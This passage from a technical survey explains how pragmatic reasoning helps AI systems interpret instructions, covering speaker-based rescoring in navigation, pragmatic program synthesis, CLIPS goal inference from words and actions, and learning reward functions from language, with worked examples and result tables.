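Fried, Hu and colleagues then moved to photographs of real buildings. The follower is given written directions for a path of about ten metres, and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the right place. They changed an existing follower in three ways. The speaker wrote instructions for 178,000 new routes as extra training data, the follower chose between neighbouring viewpoints instead of turning in 30-degree steps, and the speaker rescored the candidate routes. In buildings the follower had never seen, the success rate rose from 19.9% to 54.6%.

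With the first two changes and no rescoring, the follower succeeded 35.5% of the time. The third change, rescoring, added 19 points. Of these, 8.2 came from the wider search needed to produce a list of candidate routes, which raised success to 43.7% when the follower picked the best route from its own list. The other 10.9 came from the pragmatic step, using the speaker to score the list. In buildings from the training set, that step added only 1.7 points.

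| Task | Without the other model's score | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out an object in a room (2010) | 38.4% | 52.6% |
| Describing one of two scenes (2016) | 64% | 81% |
| Following one-sentence hallway directions (2017) | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Following complete hallway directions (2017) | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| Following directions in unseen buildings (2018) | 43.7% | 54.6% |

It is debatable how much of this is pragmatics in Grice's sense. The sofa example qualifies, because the follower has to consider what the speaker would have said instead. In another of Fried, Hu and colleagues' examples, the follower was told to stop in front of a bed and stopped at a table that looked like one. The speaker model's score corrected that too, but the follower had misidentified what it saw, and the instruction implied nothing beyond its literal meaning. The accuracy figures do not separate the two kinds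 of correction.

### Examples as utterances

People can also give instructions as examples. In programming by example, a person gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and a system called a synthesizer looks for a program that fits. Given "Gordon Freeman" and "G", Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature infers a rule that takes the first letter of the first word. Many programs usually fit the same examples, so the synthesizer can pick the wrong one. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a synthesizer that learned from "Richard Feynman" and "Mr Feynman", then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram" because it had taken the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard".

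Pu and colleagues treat input-output examples as utterances and programs as possible meanings. An example is true of a program if the program gives that output for that input, which a computer can check by running the program. The RSA formulas then apply unchanged, with no need to estimate what the utterances mean.

In the smallest case, the user has in mind one of the ten unbroken segments of a four-cell strip. The user marks cells 2 and 3 as filled, which leaves four possible segments: 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. A literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25, while the pragmatic listener gives them 0.31, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.19, respectively. The pragmatic listener ranks the full strip last because a user who meant it could have ruled out more segments by marking an end cell. Only four of the ten segments include cell 1, while six include cell 2.

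The preference is slight, but it favours the segment most people would guess, and further examples can strengthen it. Pu and colleagues also built a larger version with 17,976 patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. In their study, 48 people placed a few symbols at a time to get two robots to reproduce patterns. One robot used the literal listener and the other the pragmatic one. People communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic robot, although Pu and colleagues had not trained it on any human data.

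### Training a model to imitate the recursion

Pu and colleagues' calculation goes through every program and every example, and they say it cannot yet handle domains where these are impossible to list in full. One way around this limit is to run the recursion on a sample in advance and train a network to reproduce the results.

In an early attempt that failed, Andreas and Klein trained a network on sentences that their rescoring system had chosen, hoping it would learn to produce such sentences directly. It scored 69% on their development scenes, against 83% for the full procedure and 66% for the plain captioning model. They suggested that the network may have been too shallow, or that the randomly paired training scenes may have been so easy to tell apart that almost any caption worked.

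Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, had more success with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of text. Their training loop works as follows:

1. A speaker network proposes examples for a target pattern, such as strings that it does or does not match.
2. A listener network proposes other patterns that also fit the examples chosen so far.
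3. The program makes a small table of which examples fit which patterns, runs RSA on it, and keeps the example that best singles out the target.
4. After repeating this for many patterns, both networks train on the chosen examples, and the loop starts again.

The second step probably matters a great deal because, unlike Andreas and Klein's random scene pairs, it tests each example against patterns the listener would confuse with the target. After training, the synthesizer no longer runs the recursion. It samples 500 patterns, discards those that contradict the user's examples, and offers the one it ranks highest.

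Vaduguru and colleagues tested the pragmatically trained network with 11 people and 340 regular expressions. It was 22.8 points more accurate than the same network without the pragmatic training, a relative gain of about half. It was also as accurate as a network trained on examples that people had written for 400 patterns. Their network used human examples for only 40 patterns, and only to decide which round of training to keep.

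Naszádi and colleagues' simulations also suggest that pragmatic reasoning improves accuracy more when it is used during training than when it is added afterwards. Their listeners learned colour and shape words from an artificial speaker that often left out one of the two. Adding pragmatic reasoning after a listener had learned the words literally raised its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points with a terse speaker and 0.1 with a wordier one. In a separate comparison, a listener that reasoned about the speaker while learning reached 84.8%, against 80.7% for one that never did. The vocabulary was tiny, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real instructions.

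Later work on navigation extended the use of speakers to generate training data. Dou and Peng (2022) introduce *FOAM*, which continually updates the speaker based on how well the follower performs after training on the speaker's instructions. They report that it outperforms strong earlier systems on two navigation datasets.

### Where rescoring fails

The speaker model can only choose among the candidates the follower gives it. If the list contains five routes into the left bedroom and none into the right one, the speaker picks the best of five wrong routes. Longer lists help, but the gains shrink. In Andreas and Klein's experiments, accuracy rose from 66% with one sampled sentence to 75% with ten, 83% with a hundred and 85% with a thousand. Fried, Hu and colleagues' agent reached 50.3% with five candidate routes and 54.6% with 40.

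An agent that cannot see the whole building in advance has to move through it to list candidate routes. For a public competition, Fried, Hu and colleagues' agent had to walk every route it considered. It covered 1,257 metres per instruction on average, while the route it finally chose was under 12 metres long. That much walking would be unacceptable in a household robot, so rescoring routes in practice requires a map or some other way to try them out without moving.

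The competition result also shows that the agent had more trouble ending at the destination than finding it. It passed within three metres of the destination during its search in 96% of cases, but ended there in only 53.5%. When it came that close but ended elsewhere, either the follower never proposed stopping there or the combined score ranked another route higher. These figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

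The second weakness is that the speaker may share the follower's errors. In the bedroom example, suppose the left bedroom has a round lamp that both networks mistake for a clock. The speaker then gives "clock" a probability of 0.1 on both routes, so the speaker scores cancel and the agent goes left again, as the follower originally preferred. This is a realistic worry because Fried, Hu and colleagues trained both networks on the same human instructions and gave them image features from the same fixed image-recognition network.

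Fried, Andreas and Klein warn that a speaker trained only on matching pairs of instructions and routes may give poorly calibrated scores when the instruction does not describe the route. They keep the follower's score in the formula partly for this reason. In navigation, the speaker's score alone did nearly as well as the two combined.

### Rescoring with large language models

Many recent systems drop the separate speaker model and use a single large language model to infer what a person wants. Others keep the check against a speaker but build it from language models. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) presents CodeRSA, in which a language model writes several candidate programs for a request and then, for each program, writes an instruction that the program would satisfy. These instructions serve as the list of alternatives that RSA needs, and the model generates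 a new list for each request.

If a person asks for code to "sort the names", one candidate program might sort them from Z to A. The model would write an instruction for that candidate such as "sort the names in reverse order". A person who wanted reverse order would more likely have said that, so the candidate's score falls relative to that of the program that sorts from A to Z. However, the same model proposes the programs, writes the alternative instructions and does the scoring. If it misunderstands the request in the same way each time, the check has no independent information to expose the error.

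Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, model the listener by combining a language model with a planner. They collected 1,200 messages in which people told a partner how to find treasure on a map that the partner could only partly see. The language model translated each message into rough guidance about which way to go and which places were promising, and the planner used this guidance to try to reach the treasure. A message scored well if the planner succeeded often, took a short path and rarely requested a new translation.

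The scores predicted how well people did. In a test with 150 participants, each step up in message quality, from bad to medium to good, shortened the path by about 3.7 moves. The scores also predicted how helpful other people judged the messages to be, and a message's length added almost no information once the score was known. But the simulated listener succeeded in only 46% of attempts with messages that packed in many directions, so a low score may mean that the language model has trouble translating the message, not that a person would get lost.

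## Inferring the goal from words and actions together

Rescoring checks a follower's reading against a model of the speaker, but the instruction is the only evidence it uses. At the dinner table, the three plates the person had already put out settled the number of forks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), uses both a person's actions and their instructions to calculate how probable each possible goal is. The assistant then picks the action that should get the person to their goal at the lowest expected cost.

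They tested it mostly in a grid puzzle world, where four coloured gems often lie behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The person wants exactly one of the gems. The robot cannot pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors.

### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players who share one objective that only one of them knows. At the start, the game draws a goal and a cost for every action. The person sees both, while the assistant sees only the layout. The players then act until they reach the goal or run out of time. Assistance games come from research on aligning AI systems with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend them by letting the person also speak at any step.

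CLIPS fixes a model of how the person behaves rather than solving the game exactly. The assistant then faces an ordinary decision problem in which the goal is hidden. An exact solution would require finding a pair of strategies in which each player responds as well as possible to the other. That is intractable in general, and it may assume that people reason more like game theorists than they do.

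### From a goal to a sentence

The pragmatic speaker of RSA reasons about a listener. CLIPS avoids this nesting by assuming that the person plans for the whole team, as if one mind controlled both bodies. For a given goal, the plan assigns a probability to every pair of actions, using the softmax rule:

$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) \propto e^{-\beta \times \hat{Q}(s,\, a^h,\, a^r)}$$

Here $a^h$ is the person's action, $a^r$ is the robot's, and $s$ is the current state of the world. $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated total cost of reaching the goal if the two take those actions now. The person carries out their half of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest. Computing $\hat{Q}$ for every possible layout would take too long, so the planner searches outward from the current position and reuses its earlier estimates as the players move.

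The assistant does not know how the person values their own effort, so in the gridworld it considers four sets of costs, which differ in whether the person's other actions cost one unit or two and whether unlocking a door costs the robot one unit or five. This allows for differences in how much of the work people want to do themselves.

The model produces an instruction from the plan in four steps:

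1. At each moment the person speaks with a fixed probability.
2. If they speak, the model runs the plan forward and lists the steps worth mentioning. In the gridworld these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors.
3. It picks a random handful of these steps, at most three in the gridworld and four in the household problems, to form a command.
4. A language model, prompted with examples, puts the command into English. A command in which the robot gives the person a blue key becomes "Hand me the blue key."

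The command keeps a key's colour but drops its identity, so "the red key" can come from a plan that uses any red key on the board. The modelled speaker is less careful than RSA's pragmatic speaker, and is as ready to say "the red key" when three red keys are in view as when there is one. The command is informative only because it describes part of the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure leaves out some of the reasons a speaker might prefer one wording to another.

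Because the probability of speaking is fixed, the robot also learns nothing from silence, even though a real person who asks for no help may well not need any.

### Running the model backwards

CLIPS infers the goal by inverse planning, looking for the goal that would make the observed actions sensible. It plans forward for each candidate goal and compares the predicted actions with what the person did.

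Suppose the person is in a corridor with a gem at each end, can only step left or right, and loses one unit of utility per step. If they want the right-hand gem, stepping left loses two units more than stepping right, because they have to come back. At $\beta = 1$, the modelled person steps right 88% of the time when they want the right-hand gem and 12% of the time when they want the other. One step to the right therefore multiplies the odds on the right-hand gem by 7.4, and two steps multiply them by 55. At $\beta = 0.25$, the same two steps multiply the odds by only 2.7. An assistant that overestimates how efficiently people move will become too confident about the goal too soon, which is a reason to treat $\beta$ as uncertain, as CLIPS does.

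CLIPS treats the words in a similar way. For each candidate plan $\pi$, it goes through the commands $c$ that the plan could give rise to, and the language model scores how likely the actual sentence $u$ is as a wording of each one:

$$P(u \mid s, \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c) \times P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

The language model's probabilities take the place of RSA's list of possible utterances, as the trained speaker's do in rescoring. The researchers used OpenAI's curie and davinci-002, base models without further training to follow instructions, because that training tends to make a model overconfident in a few wordings.

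The belief update then multiplies everything together. Leaving out factors that are the same for every goal, it is

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi) \times \prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi) \times P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $t$ counts the steps so far, and the word term appears only at steps where the person spoke.

Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One gem is on the left behind a red door, one is on the right behind a red door, and one is on the right behind a blue door. The person walks to the right and says "Can you pass me the red key?" The likelihoods in the first two columns are invented.

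| Gem | Likelihood of the words | Likelihood of the actions | Posterior from words | Posterior from actions | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red door | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Right, red door | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Right, blue door | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The words fit both red doors equally well, and the walk fits both gems on the right equally well, so either source alone leaves two goals tied at a probability below one half. Multiplying the two likelihoods for each goal gives 0.04, 0.2 and 0.025. Dividing these by their total, 0.265, gives the last column, where the gem behind the right-hand red door has a probability of 0.75.

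Multiplying the likelihoods of the words and the movements is valid only if the two are independent given the plan. CLIPS assumes they are, which will sometimes be false. A person who misremembers where the red door is will walk the wrong way and also ask for the wrong key, and the calculation will count that one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

### Why the robot ignores its own past actions

The joint plan also predicts what the robot should do, so an outside observer watching the pair could reasonably use the robot's movements as evidence of the goal too. If the robot itself does this, its inference goes badly wrong.

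Suppose a robot has waited three steps for an instruction. The person is equally likely to want a gem they can reach alone or one that requires the robot to fetch a key. Under the joint plan for the first gem, the robot waits with probability 0.8 at each step, and under the plan for the second, with probability 0.2. If the robot treats its own waiting as evidence of the person's goal, the odds shift fourfold toward the first gem at each step, and after three steps it is 98% sure that the person needs no help. It then keeps waiting and becomes surer. But the robot waited because it didn't yet know what to do, not because the person chose that.

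CLIPS avoids this problem by treating the robot's actions as interventions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write with the "do" operator from the theory of causation. The update above includes only the likelihood of the person's actions $a^h$, so the odds in this example stay even. The robot's actions still change the world, and the person's reactions to those changes are evidence about their goal, as when the robot holds out a red key and the person walks past it.

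### Acting on an uncertain goal

Once it has a probability for each goal, the assistant could simply pursue the likeliest one. CLIPS instead averages the cost of each available action over all the goals and picks the action with the lowest average:

$$a^{r*} = \underset{a^r}{\arg\min} \sum_{i} P(g_i, \pi_i \mid \text{evidence}) \times \hat{Q}_{\pi_i}(s, a^h, a^r)$$

CLIPS can often help without knowing the person's exact goal. In one test problem, the person asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one, and any of three gems on the left could be the goal. The left-hand yellow key helps with all three, so CLIPS fetches it.

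It matters more in a problem where the person asks the robot to unlock a red door and there are two. One is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the more likely goal under CLIPS, but opening it can put the green gem permanently out of reach. The other leads to both gems.

For example, suppose the blue gem has a probability of 0.7 and the green one 0.3, with made-up costs. Through the first door, the blue gem costs 10 units, and losing the green gem counts as 100. Through the second door, the blue gem costs 14 and the green one 12. The expected cost is 37 for the first door and 13.4 for the second, so the robot opens the second. With these costs, the first door would be better only if the green gem's probability were below about 4%.

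CLIPS opens the safer door in this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with an assistant that picks one goal at random, according to the probabilities, and follows the best plan for that goal. That assistant opened the risky door 66% of the time. It did better than CLIPS in only one gridworld problem, where the person had moved inefficiently and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. CLIPS confidently acted on that goal, while the other assistant sometimes picked the right one.

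The protection is limited because CLIPS saves computing time by dropping any hypothesis with a probability below 0.02 when it chooses an action. That is harmless when the worst outcome is a lost gem. If a mistake could do much more harm, a 1% chance might be too large to ignore.

### How well it worked

The researchers wrote 30 gridworld problems and 25 household ones. They varied what the words and actions revealed about the goal, drawing on exploratory studies of how people communicate. The household problems covered preparing food, setting tables and serving drinks, and each had 6 to 12 possible goals. In every problem, the assistant saw the person's first few actions, received an instruction, and then had to help.

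CLIPS was compared with versions of itself that used only the words or only the actions, with two literal listeners, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The literal listeners worked out which command the sentence expressed, without considering why the person gave it. The "efficient" one carried out the command with the least effort, and the "naive" one picked any object that fitted the command.

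One hundred people in the United States also judged the gridworld problems. Each person judged 15, so each problem received 50 judgments. They ticked the gems they thought were likely to be the goal and the keys or doors the robot should act on, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the gridworld results below, precision is the share of the help given that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct help that was given.

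| Method | Probability of the true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help | Steps to the goal, relative to CLIPS | Correlation with raters on goals | Correlation with raters on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
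| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

The probability of the true goal could not always reach 1, because some problems do not contain enough information to identify it. Watching the first few actions without hearing the words was barely better than guessing among the four gems, which gives 0.25.

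CLIPS scored higher than the average rater on all three measures of accuracy. It also correlated more strongly with the raters' average than the median rater did, whose correlation was 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help. That comparison somewhat favors CLIPS, since raters could only tick boxes while CLIPS gives graded probabilities.

The words-only version chose the right help nearly as often as CLIPS, although its goal estimates were much less certain. This makes sense because an instruction usually names the help that the person wants. The gap was larger for recall because some instructions mention only part of the help. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The literal listeners bring one key, while CLIPS brings both because the plan for the red gem contains two handovers and the modelled person may mention any subset of them. In this model,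 someone who needs two keys is therefore quite likely to ask for one.

Because of this tolerance for omissions, a person who says "one red key" and means exactly one will sometimes get two. In the household problems, CLIPS had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.87, so it never left out help the person needed but sometimes added help they didn't. It gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone, and the alternatives took 1.30 to 1.48 times as many steps. No human raters judged the household problems.

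The literal listeners' scores are weak evidence of how well they would handle everyday requests, because the researchers wrote many of the problems to be ambiguous or incomplete. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary, explicit instructions.

The main experiment froze the assistant's beliefs once it had heard the instruction, so that it had the same information as the raters. Letting the assistant keep updating as the person moved hardly changed CLIPS's results in the gridworld, but it raised the precision of the actions-only version from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. In the household problems, an actions-only assistant that kept watching needed just 3% more steps than the original CLIPS. CLIPS did worse there when it kept updating, taking 12% more steps, after the robot and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other in one problem. Much of the value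 of the words is therefore that they come early, since a robot with time to watch the person will often find out the goal anyway.

### The GPT-4V comparison is out of date

GPT-4V did worst, but this early 2024 baseline used a preview version of the model and does not describe current models. It also mostly tested visual perception. The model got a single picture of the grid and no worked examples. It invented labels for objects and failed to notice which gems were behind which doors, although it correctly assumed in its written reasoning that people fetch keys to open doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the scene.

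Later work supports that guess. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of the same grids, wrote 20 instructions for them and presented both to language models as text. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the intended gem 50% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 60%. With seven examples and some extra rules, GPT-4o reached 85% and DeepSeek-R1 80%. The 52 students they also tested scored 80%. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, reached only 30%.

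These percentages are shares of correct answers, so they aren't comparable with CLIPS's 0.74, which is an average probability. The design also doesn't separate the effect of newer models from that of text grids. One of the extra rules for the models was to infer the desired gem even when the instruction was unclear. With 20 problems, the difference between 80% and 85% is one problem.

The partial instruction still caused errors. When the person said "Give me a red key for this door?" but needed two, DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer key and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other. People also struggled with the hardest problem, which had one red key in the open and another behind a blue door. Only 56% of the students worked out what the person wanted.

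### Listed goals, simulated people and no questions

CLIPS has three main limits. First, someone has to list every goal in advance, and a goal missing from the list can never gain any probability. In the table-setting problems the list stops at four people, so if the person is expecting five, the robot can become nearly certain that there will be four. Second, someone has to specify by hand which steps are worth mentioning. Third, the number of possible commands grows quickly with the length of the plan.

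The second is that a computer program played the person. It followed a sensible plan to the true goal and stopped cooperating if the robot's behaviour looked ten times more like random movement than like help. Its movements came from much the same kind of planner that CLIPS uses to interpret them, and the researchers wrote the instructions it gave. The raters were real people, but they only watched and judged, so nobody in the experiment had to put a goal of their own into words.

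Third, the assistant cannot ask questions. The averaging formula adds up the costs of plans that are each computed as if the goal were known, so an action that only reveals information, such as a question, can never look worthwhile.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of the second limit. The researchers asked five people what they would say to a robot in 66 household scenes, recorded 280 spoken instructions, and produced versions with background noise, foreign accents and mispronounced words. The system normally relies on the transcript. When the transcript makes no sense or gets a low score, the system uses inverse planning to infer the goal from what the person is doing, then picks the request that best fits both the transcript and the goal. In one demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and then made a request that the speech recognizer transcribed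 as "CD box", and the robot fetched the cereal.

Overall, SIFToM identified the right task 74% of the time, compared with 70% for Google's Gemini Pro given the same context, 64% for a pipeline that used only the transcript, and 80% for human listeners. On 36 videos of people instructing a real robot, it scored 83% and human viewers scored 100%. SIFToM still requires a full list of goals.

Several newer systems have a language model propose the goals instead of relying on a fixed list. *AutoToM* (2025) keeps the structure of Bayesian inverse planning but uses a language model to suggest a small set of hypotheses and estimate each likelihood. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) is about helping a person steer a robot arm when they might want to open the oven, pour coffee or do something nobody anticipated. It uses a particle filter, which tracks a changing sample of hypotheses instead of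 a complete list.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the BALI system on cooking. The person gives a vague preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the preference and the actions so far, scores them, and drops those that later actions rule out. In 967 simulated sessions, averaging about 23 steps, a version of BALI that asked no questions took 4.9 useless steps per session, while the alternatives took between 11 and 14.

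BALI was hardly better at naming the dish, though. Its first guess was right 57.5% of the time, against 56.7% for a system that used only dialogue. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 79% when BALI could ask a question or two. BALI also took more useless steps without a list of possible recipes, 4.9 against 1.9 when it was given the 30 recipes. With that list, a method that only watched the person's actions took 2.1, so the words added little. That fits the household results for CLIPS, where watching for long enough was nearly as good as listening.

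BALI's probabilities also have a weaker basis than those of CLIPS. They come from a language model's judgments of how well each goal fits, not from working out what a person with that goal would do and say. Ghose and colleagues list the variability and opacity of those judgments among their system's limits. They tested BALI on a real robot with three people from their research group, and each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute.

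*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the Bayesian structure. A person and a robot arm build a block structure together, each seeing only a drawing of how it should look from their own side. For each of four candidate drawings, one language-model call predicts what the person would do, and another compares the predictions with what the person did. The result replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The robot can also talk with its partner.

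The five participants, all graduate students, finished in 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. The average probability assigned to the correct drawing rose after each update. Five people are too few to establish that the effect exists, let alone its size. But they were real people with a goal that the robot could not see, a situation that CLIPS's experiments only simulated.

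Real homes add a difficulty that none of the grid puzzles have. *MindZero* (2026), which trains a model to infer goals from actions alone, notes that a household helper cannot see everything at once and has to work out which objects the person needs, how many, and where they go.

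## Inferring lasting preferences from a single request

CLIPS infers a goal that lasts only as long as the task. To learn a reward function, which carries over to later tasks, an agent has to infer from the speaker's choice of words what they prefer in other situations.

Suppose a traveller tells a booking program "the evening one", and next month leaves the choice to the program:

| Trip | Flight | Price | Stops |
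|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Evening | $120 | One |
| Today | Noon | $210 | None |
| Next month | Morning | $110 | One |
| Next month | Evening | $230 | None |

Suppose a traveller who mainly cares about price would ask for today's evening flight with probability 0.9, and one who mainly wants to avoid stops would do so with probability 0.1. If the program initially considered the two types equally likely, then after the request it assigns a 90% probability to the traveller mainly caring about price. Next month, when the evening flight is twice the price of the morning flight, it books the morning flight. A literal agent, which learned only that the traveller asked for an evening flight, books the evening one.

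The 90% depends on there being only two kinds of traveller. A third kind prefers to fly in the evening and would also ask for today's evening flight with probability 0.9. If all three kinds are equally likely at the start, the probabilities after the request are 0.47 for price, 0.05 for stops and 0.47 for time of day. Next month's evening flight suits the last two kinds, so it is now slightly more likely to be the right choice. Today's request can't show whether the traveller cares about price or departure time, because the cheap flight was also the evening flight.

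### What the wording adds

A traveller's words can help distinguish between preferences that would explain the same choice. In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight happens to be expensive. The customer named the airline and not the price, so they probably chose the flight for its airline, and the agent should stay unsure about their price preference. An agent that saw only the choice might infer that the customer likes expensive flights.

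Their speaker model mixes two reasons for choosing words:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid r, O) = \alpha \times P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r, O) + (1-\alpha) \times P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r)$$

Here $u$ is the utterance, $r$ is the reward function and $O$ is the set of flights on offer. In the action term, the speaker chooses a flight using the softmax rule, then picks words that would lead an ordinary follower to choose it. In the reward term, the speaker describes their preferences without regard to today's flights. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the speaker focuses on today's choice rather than their general preferences. The listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker model, as in RSA.

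In the booking example, suppose the traveller can call today's flights "the evening one" or "the cheap one", and "the noon one" or "the direct one". A speaker who only wants to pick out a flight uses either of its names half the time. A speaker who describes a preference uses the matching phrase 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. After hearing "the evening one", the listener's probabilities are:

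| Assumed speaker | Price | Stops | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only picks out a flight (α = 1) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Does both (α = 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Only describes preferences (α = 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the program books the evening flight next month, as the literal agent does. If the traveller had said "the cheap one", the price and evening figures would swap, and the program would book the morning flight. The inference from "the evening one" to a concern about price therefore needs more support than the two-traveller calculation suggests. It is most reliable when the traveller had no easy way to mention price.

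Lin and colleagues tested the model on conversations between pairs of online workers. One played a customer with randomly drawn weights on eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops. The other played an assistant who had to learn these preferences over six rounds, each with three new flights. The data contain 2,568 messages from 813 games. The researchers set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. The players had communicated best in these games, so every model probably performs better on them than it would with ordinary users.

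Each model was scored on how often its inferred preferences picked the customer's true favourite from three new flights, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The mixed model scored 59.1%, compared with 57.8% for a version that treated words only as descriptions of preferences and 52.8% for the older, action-only approach, which used only the flight the words pointed to. Most of the gain over the older approach therefore came from treating words as descriptions of preferences. Even so, a program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the rest would have scored 60.2%.

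Words helped most in the early rounds, since people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. They also tend to repeat themselves, whereas each new choice of flight gives evidence about all eight features. Comparing the words with other things the customer might have said was also important. Two versions that skipped this comparison and predicted preferences directly from the message scored 53.6% and 52.7%.

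The model can't distinguish sentences that express a lasting preference from those that just identify a good option. Lin and colleagues give the example "i like the cheap jetblue flight", which might express a fondness for JetBlue or just identify a good flight. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.5 throughout. Choosing the more accurate version in each round would have raised the score to 62.9%, but that requires knowing the answer.

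### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, address this ambiguity by asking how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In their game, a guide who knows what every mushroom is worth advises a tourist. The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("spotted is worth +1"). A tourist who cannot find the mushroom in an instruction picks at random. The horizon $H$ is the number of patches the tourist will visit, of which the guide sees only the first. The value of an utterance is

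$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H} \times U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) \times U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where the two terms are the reward it brings in this patch and, on average, in a random later one.

For example, let green be worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, with spots adding 1 and stripes subtracting 1. The first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). Working through the game's rules gives these values:

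| Utterance | This patch | Later patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if there is only one patch to visit. With four patches, the guide should talk about green, even though nothing green is in sight. Simulations by Sumers and colleagues show the same shift from instructions to descriptions as the number of patches to visit grows. When each patch contains more mushrooms, instructions remain the better choice for longer horizons, because a single feature is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

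Since short-horizon speakers prefer instructions, a listener can use the form of an utterance to judge how widely to apply it:

$$P(r \mid u, s) \propto \sum_{H} P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid r, s, H) \times P(H) \times P(r)$$

where $s$ is the patch in view. After an instruction, this listener suspects that the guide was thinking only of the present patch and generalizes cautiously.

To test this, 99 people advised 28 tourists each, choosing from drop-down menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four. The researchers gave the 2,772 utterances to several listeners and calculated the average reward each listener would earn in a random patch. Always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75.

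| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Infers H | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because people did not follow the theory exactly. Pragmatic inference added 0.42 on average for instructions but subtracted 0.07 for descriptions.

The loss on descriptions arises because the model guide cares only about the tourist's reward, and such a guide should exaggerate. In the example above, "spotted is worth +2" is false, but with two patches to visit, saying it is worth 0.81, against 0.67 for the true statement. The pragmatic listener therefore suspects that "+1" might mean "+2". The participants almost always told the truth, so the listener should have believed their statements instead of discounting them.

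Menus also made the listener's job easier than free speech would have. An earlier study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), used natural language and reports that its "pragmatic" model came close to human performance at learning rewards from what people said.

### Words, demonstrations and corrections under one rule

People also show their preferences by what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating any such behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made with the softmax rule:

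$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta \times \bar{r}(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta \times \bar{r}(c')}}$$

The person chose $c$ but could have chosen any of the $c'$, and $\bar{r}(c)$ is the average reward of the robot behaviours that $c$ stands for. To apply the rule, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for:

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What it stands for |
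|---|---|---|
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | All routes that miss the rug, equally likely |
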